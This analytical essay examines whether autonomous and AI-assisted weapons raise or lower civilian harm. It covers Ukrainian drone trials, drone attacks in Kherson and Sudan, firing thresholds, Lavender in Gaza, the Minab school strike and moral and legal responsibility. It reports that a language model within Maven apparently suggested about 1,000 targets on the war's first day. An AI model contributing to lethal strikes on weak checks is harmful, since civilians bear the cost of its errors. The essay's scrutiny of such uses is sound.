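Better measurements exist for terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen the target. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial with seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven teams passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts.

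That is a good result but a lenient test. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits three times in four would pass about 84 per cent of the time, close to the six passes out of seven that the ministry reported. The result is therefore consistent with drones that miss a quarter of their shots, though seven teams are far too few to establish the hit rate. More importantly, the published scenario had one armoured vehicle and no civilian traffic, so it tested whether the drones could hit a vehicle when there was no other they could hit by mistake.

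The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This figure counts hits but not attempts, so it doesn't show whether the success rate rose. If attempts had increased twentyfold, the rate would have halved.

Terminal guidance could still help civilians, because a drone that loses its signal over a village comes down wherever it happens to be, while one with terminal guidance has a better chance of reaching the vehicle its pilot chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes signal loss as a main reason for developing such drones. It judged in 2025 that they still relied on people to tell targets apart. That may be changing with the Molniya and the Hornet, but the published hit rates come from drones that relied on people in this way.

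The best humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is probably drones that shoot down other drones. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports an announcement by Fedorov, then defence minister, about interceptors that target the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. An operator picks the target and gives the order, and software automates 95 per cent of the process from launch to interception. Interceptors can make mistakes, as American Patriot missiles did when they brought down allied aircraft in 2003, but a drone with no crew is a much less troubling target than a truck on a public road. Fedorov said the system had passed combat tests near Kharkiv, but he gave no figures for drones stopped or lives saved. Because a person still selects the target, any lives saved are evidence for automatic steering, not for automatic target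 selection.

### Drones that people aim

Human control is a low standard to beat when the humans don't care about civilians or mean to kill them. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city just across the Dnipro from Russian positions, Russian operators have repeatedly attacked residents with short-range drones. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in 2025 that these attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The pilot watches live video until the drone explodes or drops its bomb, so he can see that he is attacking a woman on a bicycle. He has the information and time that critics of autonomous weapons want a human to have.

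The drone attacks in Kherson are therefore strong evidence against treating human control as a safeguard in itself. A machine that attacked only armoured vehicles would not have attacked the woman. But the army that sends the pilot would also write the machine's target profile, and in Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian findings are right, a profile included propane tanks at petrol stations. Human control protects civilians only when the operator is willing to call off an attack and his commanders want him to.

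The numbers are far larger in Sudan, where the army and a rival force, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office verified the killing of at least 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them (nearly three-quarters) in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). In the first half of the year, UN staff counted 20 drone attacks on civilian vehicles, 17 on fuel tankers and depots, 16 on hospitals and other healthcare sites, and at least 39 on markets. Both sides use drones, and Radio Generation's *Sudan drone strikes kill 1,630 civilians as UN counts 2,230 deaths* (2026) quotes the UN's finding that the strikes hit certain locations repeatedly. Repeated strikes on the same places are much harder to explain as mistakes than a single strike would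 be, and the UN saw in them a worrying lack of concern for civilian life.

The true number of deaths is almost certainly higher. Shorouk News' *الطائرات المسيرة مسئولة عن نحو 75% من وفيات المدنيين في حرب السودان* (2026) attributes the undercount to internet and telephone cuts in the fighting areas and the difficulty of telling dead civilians from dead fighters. The count also leaves out people who die later because a strike destroyed something they needed. Li Fung, who leads the UN Human Rights Office's team for Sudan, described 29 strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations across 11 states between 20 October and 4 November, which the UN attributes to the Rapid Support Forces. She warned that power cuts and fuel shortages endanger dialysis, surgery, vaccines and clean water (allAfrica, *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN*, 2026).

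None of these deaths is evidence about autonomous weapons. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, writes on allAfrica (2026) that the drone attacks in Sudan, and earlier ones in Ethiopia and Somalia, "do not establish autonomous targeting". The word "drone" refers only to the aircraft, not to how its target was chosen. The Sudanese figures also don't prove that a pilot was watching every time, because some drones fly to coordinates that a person has entered. They do show that people can use drones to kill civilians on a large scale without any software that selects targets.

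### Why nobody can yet compare the two

The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia and the 1,630 in Sudan don't show whether autonomous drones are more or less dangerous to civilians than piloted ones, because the figures count deaths without counting attacks. For the same reason, the danger can't be judged from the fact that the first documented deadly Russian attack of this kind on civilians killed three people. The two records also come from different wars and armies, with different targets.

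Investigators often don't know whether a person or software selected the target. A few days after the July strike, another Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring at least three. UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) gives the regional governor's account of the fire and the casualties but no information on how the drone was guided, so it could have been autonomous or piloted. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make unlawful attacks easier to deny.

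The evidence investigators find is also biased toward failed attacks. Much of the physical evidence about the Molniyas came from drones that failed to explode, because a drone that explodes tends to destroy its own computer. Failures are therefore overrepresented among the attacks identified as autonomous, and a successful autonomous attack may be recorded as an ordinary drone strike. This could make autonomous weapons look less reliable than they are. It could also make them look less deadly, if deaths from their successful attacks are counted as deaths from piloted drones.

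Even if investigators solved these problems and sorted every attack correctly, the averages could be misleading, because armies may use the two kinds of weapon in different places. In this invented example, each weapon is used in 100 attacks, and the autonomous one kills twice as many civilians per attack as the piloted one in both open country and towns.

| Weapon | Open country | Towns | Total deaths |
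|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 10 attacks, 1 death | 90 attacks, 90 deaths | 91 |
| Autonomous | 90 attacks, 18 deaths | 10 attacks, 20 deaths | 38 |

The autonomous weapon looks less than half as deadly overall only because the army used it mostly where few civilians live. If the places were reversed, a safer autonomous weapon could look worse than a piloted one. Real wars will contain both patterns. An army may start by sending autonomous weapons against isolated radars, as the ICRC says most have done, or it may send them into towns where jamming is too heavy for pilots to stay connected.

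A fair comparison would need at least the following for each attack, whether or not it hit anything:

- whether a person or software selected the object, and whether the link was working at that moment
- the target profile, the search area, the time limit and the certainty that the software needed before attacking
- the civilian-harm limit that the commander was working under
- the intended target, the object the weapon hit, and how many civilians were nearby
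- misses, crashes and attacks that an operator or the software called off
- civilian deaths and injuries, confirmed by someone other than the attacker

Armies keep most of this secret, and they have sensible reasons to. An enemy who knew the target profile would repaint his trucks so they didn't match it, and one who knew the certainty threshold could work out how much camouflage he needed. But secrecy also hides results that would embarrass the army. Hassen suggests that governments buying these weapons should make suppliers disclose the targeting functions and test results, and should reassess the weapon whenever the software changes. Reassessment matters because a manufacturer can change the software overnight, and the old version's error rate may then be a poor guide to the new version's.

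If Barros is right about what the Hornet can do, it might come closest to a fair test. Its owners could compare attacks by the same model of drone on the same roads, with and without a working link. The comparison would still be flawed, because Russian troops probably jam most heavily around whatever they most want to protect. Drones that lost their links would tend to be near depots and convoys, with more soldiers and perhaps fewer civilians around them.

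A safer approach would be to have the software select targets without attacking them. The army could run it on video from flights where a pilot selects the targets, record what it would have hit, and have independent analysts check both sets of choices against what was actually on the road. The trial would show how often software and pilots mistake a civilian lorry for a military one in the same footage, though it wouldn't reproduce collisions like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

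## How much depends on the objectives and limits a government sets?

In a trial that compared software with pilots on the same footage, someone would still have to decide how certain the software must be before it marks an object as a target. That decision can affect the result as much as the quality of the software does.

### From an objective to a firing threshold

Suppose a government wants to cut an enemy's supplies before winter. Staff officers turn that aim into settings for a loitering munition, which will search a stretch of main road for army lorries for up to three hours. The officers rule out any strike they expect to kill more than two bystanders. An earlier deadline would probably push them to widen the search area or lengthen the search, even if no minister mentioned either.

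The remaining setting is the firing threshold, the minimum certainty required before the software attacks. Army lorries tend to score higher than civilian ones, but the scores overlap, so with a lower threshold the software attacks more of both.

In this invented example, 1,000 lorries use the main road and 50 of them are military. A loose threshold correctly marks 90 per cent of the military lorries and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 950. A strict threshold correctly marks 60 per cent and wrongly marks 0.5 per cent. The last row of the table shows the results of using the loose threshold on a track near the front, where 50 of the 100 lorries are military. All the results are averages.

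| Orders | Military lorries hit | Civilian lorries hit | Civilian share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, loose threshold | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Main road, strict threshold | 30 | 4.75 | 14% |
| Track near the front, loose threshold | 45 | 2.5 | 5% |

Every row uses the same classifier, and only the orders differ. On the main road, loosening the threshold destroys 15 more military lorries and about 43 more civilian ones, or nearly three civilian lorries for each extra military one. Ministers may never see that figure. But if they insist on destroying 40 of the 50 army lorries, one search at the strict threshold won't be enough, so an officer has to loosen the threshold, search again or tell them no.

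Moving the weapon to the track protects civilians better than tightening the threshold does, and it destroys just as many army lorries. But the government may have to wait for 50 army lorries to reach the track, and some will have unloaded by then. A government in a hurry will be tempted to use the loose threshold on the main road.

The definition of the target matters too. If the defence ministry rules that any lorry carrying fuel is military, the army will record some of the 47.5 mistakes as correct hits, though the same drivers die. The civilian-harm limit is separate and covers people standing near an object that the software has identified correctly. An army can combine a very strict threshold with a very generous limit, or the reverse.

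### Lavender and the limits in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is probably the best-documented case of an army changing such settings during a war. The system involved, Lavender, is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. Officers authorised the strikes and aircrews carried them out. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war.

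According to these officers, the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male. Two said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant, where it had previously allowed none. They also said that the army had several times approved more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander.

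If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the rate may well have been higher. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. He also said whenever the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police and civil defence workers. As with the lorries, a lower threshold normally raises the share of marked people who are misidentified, so a sample checked at the original threshold can't establish the error rate at later ones. The checkers may also have counted some civilians as correct identifications. A source who worked with the data team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants.

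Even so, the limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the software's mistakes. In 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, a 10 per cent error rate means 10 misidentified men, while a limit of 15 allows up to 1,500 other people to die in those strikes. Many strikes presumably killed far fewer than the limit allowed, but even if the average were a tenth of it, bystanders would outnumber the misidentified men by 15 to 1. Perfect software would have saved the 10 men but not the bystanders. The officers also said that the army preferred to bomb these men at home, usually at night with their families there, and used unguided bombs because precision bombs were too expensive to use on junior targets.

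The army seems to have loosened its targeting rules before it turned to software. The officers said that in earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after checking each one at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. The list was then too long to check by hand, so the army turned to software. The army probably couldn't have applied the looser rules on that scale without Lavender.

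The short reviews were also partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A hundred officers could have spent half an hour on every name in 23 eight-hour days. Half an hour might not have been enough, and the army might not have had a hundred officers to spare. But one of Abraham's sources defended the short reviews by saying that junior militants weren't worth the manpower, which is a judgment about priorities rather than about what was possible.

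Israel's military, the IDF, rejects much of this account. In a response to the Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to check each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike rather than by category. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

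Part of the dispute may be about words. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains that people set the attributes of a Hamas member in advance, and the software then fills a layer of data with everyone who fits. One person could reasonably call that a database and another a targeting machine. The disagreement about checks and limits is more serious, because whether officers had to examine each name independently is a question of fact. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems. Six insiders' accounts of their own work are decent evidence, but the insiders are anonymous, and only two vouched for the limit of 15 or 20.

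### The school in Minab

In Gaza, the officers described a limit that allowed many deaths. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building was full of children, but American planners apparently expected none there. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, which counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

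The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible for the attack on the school, which President Trump at one point blamed on Iran. The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Officers at Central Command, which conducted the attack, had built the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

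Unnamed officials later described the inquiry to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the old classification had survived despite clear signs of change. Satellite pictures show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and play markings on the ground in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

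AI had a part in the strike, though it probably wasn't the original cause. Someone entered the site, wrongly classified, into the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some officers expected the software to flag stale intelligence, and nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The same wrong entry could have misled officers working from a paper list. The published accounts don't suggest that the missiles selected their own target.

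The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This doesn't show that Claude suggested the school.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that attributes the failure more directly to people. In it, three sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that officers trusted software to warn them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program, or different people saw them, but both accounts describe people in a hurry.

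The pressure to act quickly came from political leaders. According to the officials, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven had helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. In principle, the military could have used the time saved to check the targets again.

The Pentagon also had far fewer people to do that checking. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm by mapping where civilians are and looking for less dangerous ways to attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams, and people with direct knowledge said he cut the staff of several by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If checking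 a target hypothetically took an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need about six months.

No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attributed to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the teams in planning. The officials weren't sure a review would have caught the mistake, but checking recent satellite images might well have, given how visible the playground was. NDTV reported that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but someone still has to check the satellite images.

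A stricter civilian-harm limit probably wouldn't have saved the school. Planners who believe a building is a naval office expect few or no civilian deaths there, so the strike could pass even if the limit were zero. A limit only prevents harm that someone has checked for, so the number of people checking matters as much as the limit itself. Arkin's ethical governor might also have allowed the attack, because it would have used the same outdated data to identify the building.

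Software could do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies. NDTV mentions a simpler check proposed by targeting experts, an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps. If such checks work, they are a good argument for using AI in targeting, but they also suggest that the Pentagon could have asked for them before the war or delayed the attack until it had them.

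UN investigators were harsher than the officials who spoke of missed opportunities. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*), and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

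### Roff's strategic robot problem

An army has to decide which objects it may lawfully attack, which of those are worth attacking, and in what order. Heather Roff, an American scholar of military ethics, argued in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) that the debate about autonomous weapons had neglected the last two decisions. Most of the debate concerned whether a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, as though the list of targets already existed. Roff calls drawing up that list "inherently strategic", and argues that a machine that does it undermines the existing command structure and leaves people with no real function in it.

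A hypothetical case shows why the target list is strategic. A government wants to push an invader out of a border district and then negotiate. The invader's supplies arrive over one bridge, which is a lawful target. Destroying the bridge would cut off the invading troops' ammunition, but it would also trap them in the district, where they might fight to the last. Leaving it open would let them go home. The right choice depends on what the government wants and what it thinks the enemy will do, which even a perfect sensor can't determine. A machine that ranks targets by their value to the enemy's army would put the bridge first, and destroying it could prolong the war even though the strike was lawful.

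Roff's problem arises for software that works out for itself what would help to win, not for every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles doesn't choose among strategies, and a munition with a fixed target profile attacks a type of object that people have already chosen as a target.

One could object that ministers already delegate target lists to staff officers without losing control of the war. But a minister can ask an officer why a bridge is on the list, and an officer who had heard about negotiations might have left it off. Software could perhaps explain its rankings too, and planners could tell it about the negotiations. So the argument depends on whether commanders can understand why a target is on the list and have time to remove it.

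Recent wars only partly support Roff. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, people made the strategic choice to attack every member of Hamas's military wing, and Lavender supplied the names. Iran comes closer to what she feared. Maven helped condense into minutes work that included assessing how each target fitted the operation's objectives, which is the sort of judgment she wanted to leave to people. But the assault was overwhelming, as political leaders had asked. The software seems to have taken over some of the reasoning about which targets would serve the government's aim, but the government still set that aim. This supports Roff's call for caution but doesn't show that a machine has taken over anyone's strategy.

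### Who sets the limits, and who can change them

A government that respects the law could choose strict settings for its autonomous weapons, and these would plausibly restrain its forces more reliably than orders to soldiers would. A tired or grieving soldier may ignore an order to hold fire unless he is nearly certain of his target, but a weapon's threshold for firing stays where people set it. *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (Dawes, 2022), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, quotes a summary of Arkin's stronger view that autonomous weapons "could be programmed to never break the laws of war". That goes too far, because a weapon that mistakes a school for a barracks can't be relied on to obey a rule about schools.

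The senior officer who described Lavender's changing threshold made a similar argument. He told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the killing easier. But the people in his own organisation who chose the software's settings were under constant pressure to find more targets, and they lowered the threshold when they ran short.

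How well a software limit holds therefore depends on the procedure for changing it. In Arkin's design, the two-key permission protects the rules that come from the laws of war but not the certainty threshold or the rules of engagement, the limits an impatient government would most want to loosen.

Dawes mainly replies that people will program and reprogram the weapons, and that some armed forces care little for the law. An abusive government could set a low threshold, a high limit on civilian deaths and a target profile that matches people who aren't fighters. He also expects limits to loosen as armies get used to each step. The weapons are likely to be cheap, so armed groups would probably acquire them too.

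Both arguments rely on the fact that software working as intended makes a military follow its orders more closely, whether those orders are decent or criminal. So the danger autonomous weapons add under an abusive government depends partly on how often its soldiers would otherwise disobey.

Dawes's own evidence suggests that soldiers may not disobey very often. He cites decades of research finding that the people who commit atrocities are mostly ordinary, and that the system around them matters more than their personalities. He uses this to argue that machines, which the same systems produce, would be no better. But it also means that human soldiers are a weaker safeguard than critics of autonomous weapons sometimes suppose. The Russian drone pilots who hunted residents of Kherson could see whom they were attacking. Dawes can answer that people find it harder to kill at close range, and that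 autonomous weapons would put them further away than ever. That is probably true of infantry, but much less so of pilots who already kill through a screen.

The counter-reply is stronger on scale. A government that wants to attack thousands of people needs many pilots, analysts and officers, and a few refusals can slow it down even if most people comply. With autonomous weapons, it would need fewer people willing to take part, and there would be fewer witnesses. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender's threshold and the permitted number of deaths comes from officers who used the system and talked to a reporter. If a government built the same limits into its weapons, only a few people might know what they were.

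## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills civilians?

If only a few people know what limits a government has built into a weapon, investigators will struggle to work out who was at fault when it kills the wrong people. Some philosophers argue that even if we knew everything about a wrongful attack, it could be unfair to blame anyone for it. They call this a responsibility gap. Legal responsibility is a separate question. The law holds states, commanders and civilian leaders to different standards, so the victims' relatives could have a good claim against a state even if no court could convict anyone of a crime.

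### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He wrote mostly about lifts, medical software and robot pets, but his argument covers any machine that keeps learning while people use it:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
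2. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user by explaining what the machine will do. If a candle burns down the house, we blame the user, but if it explodes, we blame the maker.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to experiences that nobody chose for it.
4. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict what it will do in a particular situation.
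5. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office tower and then strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He didn't think society would give up such machines, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't misidentified them. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow then asks whom we should try for the war crime:

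1. Fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths, because we owe that much to the people we kill and to their relatives.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Nor can they answer for choices they couldn't predict, any more than parents can for children who have left home.
3. A commander who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and it would be unfair to punish him.
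4. The machine can't be responsible, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and it can't suffer.
5. That leaves nobody, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth step, and the parties to the CCW have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The third step is much more doubtful. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, it may be similar enough to artillery that the commander remains responsible. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine has something like aims of its own. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be blamed.

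A munition that compares a radar signal with a stored target profile has no aims. It could well surprise the officer who launched it, as a shell could. Matthias's version of the argument requires only that the machine keeps learning, not that it has aims, but the ICRC thinks a weapon that kept learning after launch would probably be unlawful. The responsibility gap that philosophers describe therefore covers few of the weapons that armies are known to have used. If the Ukrainian account is right, it doesn't cover the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose that target.

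Sparrow also doubts that human approval of each attack would solve the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision but relied on information he had no time to check. This worry is fair when a pilot has seconds to act, but it is less persuasive as a defence of an army that had days to check a target and chose not to.

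### Taking a known risk

The most common reply is that people who knowingly risk other people's lives must answer for the results. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that officers who launch an autonomous weapon know it may do something they didn't foresee. If they launch it anyway, they have chosen to expose civilians to that danger.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and nobody thinks the children's immaturity casts doubt on Kony's responsibility for the people they killed. Kony wanted atrocities and a decent commander doesn't, but Simpson and Müller think people are also responsible for harm they cause through negligence. Someone who lets a learner take a car out alone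 is responsible if the learner crashes, even though the learner can almost drive.

This reply seems to defeat the claim that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't show how much blame anyone deserves. A commander may have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly. Simpson and Müller deal with this by borrowing the idea of a tolerance from engineering. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or an overloaded lorry's driver is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making every bridge that strong would waste money that could save lives elsewhere.

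An autonomous weapon could have a tolerance, meaning an acceptable error rate. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Public authorities would set this rate, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled their duties, some civilians would still die, but nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use.

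They attach two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an army of human soldiers, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam built above a village in a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, but the villagers can reasonably accept this new danger if they are less likely to drown than before.

This is probably the best answer to Sparrow, but its first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because more attacks can cancel out a lower error rate.

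It also matters who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the other million to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths is then

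19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11

The second policy saves more lives, but a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Lenman objects that this can't be justified to them. An army might create the same problem if autonomous weapons reduced deaths across a country but made life more dangerous in one town near the front, where jamming keeps piloted drones away. It would be hard to justify that danger to the town's residents by pointing to the lower national total.

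Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a weapon had met its tolerance. Simpson and Müller note that we can't tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe, because we need to know how many people took it. Similarly, we can't tell from one family's deaths whether a weapon kills too many civilians. As long as armies keep their attack records secret, a government could claim that any particular death was within the acceptable rate, and nobody outside the army could prove it wrong.

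### Sharing the blame

Another reply is that responsibility belongs to the organisation that used the weapon. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that it should be shared throughout the military chain of command. One officer sets the rules, another picks the area and a third launches the weapon, and each is responsible for their part. This fits how armies work. It also includes the senior people who set the civilian-harm limit, whom Sparrow leaves off his short list of those who might be responsible.

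When many people share the blame, each may feel little of it. Many people had a part in the strike on the school in Minab, from the staff who handled the outdated data to the leaders who demanded speed, and each could say that someone else's mistake mattered more. Sharing responsibility works only if records show who did what and leaders can't treat their own share as too small to matter.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose instead that one person of sufficiently high standing agree to answer for whatever the weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Victims would at least know whom to blame, and a general who had agreed to this would have a good reason to read the test results. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. If the general did everything reasonable, punishing him for an error he couldn't have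 prevented looks like the unfairness that worried Sparrow. A minister might also use the arrangement to avoid blame.

Leveringhaus also replies that killing in war may be permissible because of what the target has done, whether or not anyone can answer for the attack. On this view, an enemy soldier who poses a threat might be a legitimate target even if no one is responsible for the machine that shoots him. That may help to justify attacks on soldiers, but it doesn't justify killing civilians who posed no threat.

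### When the state answers

The easiest part legally is connecting the weapon to the state that used it. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them in December 2001. Under them, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

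Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, as the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that this rule applies whether a person or a machine carried out the act. So a government can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The dispute over what Palantir's software contributed to the Minab strike may matter to Palantir, but it doesn't affect whether the United States is responsible for the missiles.

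Attribution is harder if the state gives the weapon to a militia. Article 8 then applies, and the International Court of Justice has required the state to have "effective control" over the operation. As Nayak and colleagues explain, the court's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua held that financing and equipping the fighters, and even selecting their targets, wasn't enough. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility would therefore do better to give its autonomous weapons to an allied militia than to claim they had malfunctioned.

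Most disputes would arise over the other requirement, a breach. The laws of war allow for honest mistakes by attackers and for some bystander deaths, so a civilian death isn't automatically a breach. The victims' side would have to show, for instance, that the army failed to take feasible precautions or used the weapon where it couldn't distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. The victims' side wouldn't have to prove that any individual meant to kill civilians.

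Even a state that is clearly responsible may face no consequences, because the laws of war have no court that every state must obey. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that experts or governments have attributed to states. They found comparatively strong technical evidence but almost no compensation or legal consequences. One of the operations was NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. States may find cyberattacks easier to deny than drone strikes, but these cases show that identifying the responsible state is often not enough to make it compensate victims or face legal consequences.

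### When a person can go to prison

Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a criminal conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who programs a weapon to hit buses because civilians ride in them clearly meets this test, and using an autonomous weapon is no defence. An officer who aims at army lorries and hits a bus by mistake usually doesn't meet it.

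In between are people who don't want civilians to die but know that they might. The ICTY (2004), a UN court for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, considered how much risk is enough for guilt when it heard the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The trial judges had held that an officer is guilty of ordering a crime if he knows his troops might commit one and accepts that risk. They applied this to Blaškić's orders to the military police because he knew some of them were criminals.

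The appeal judges thought this standard was far too broad, because any order in war carries some risk of a crime and every commander would be guilty. They instead required "awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying out the order. They didn't put a number on "substantial", but a remote possibility is clearly not enough. They resentenced Blaškić to nine years in prison, according to the ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* (2004).

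Under command responsibility, a superior who ordered nothing can still be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his control. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* covers military commanders who knew of the crimes or "should have known" about them in the circumstances. Civilian superiors, such as most ministers, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

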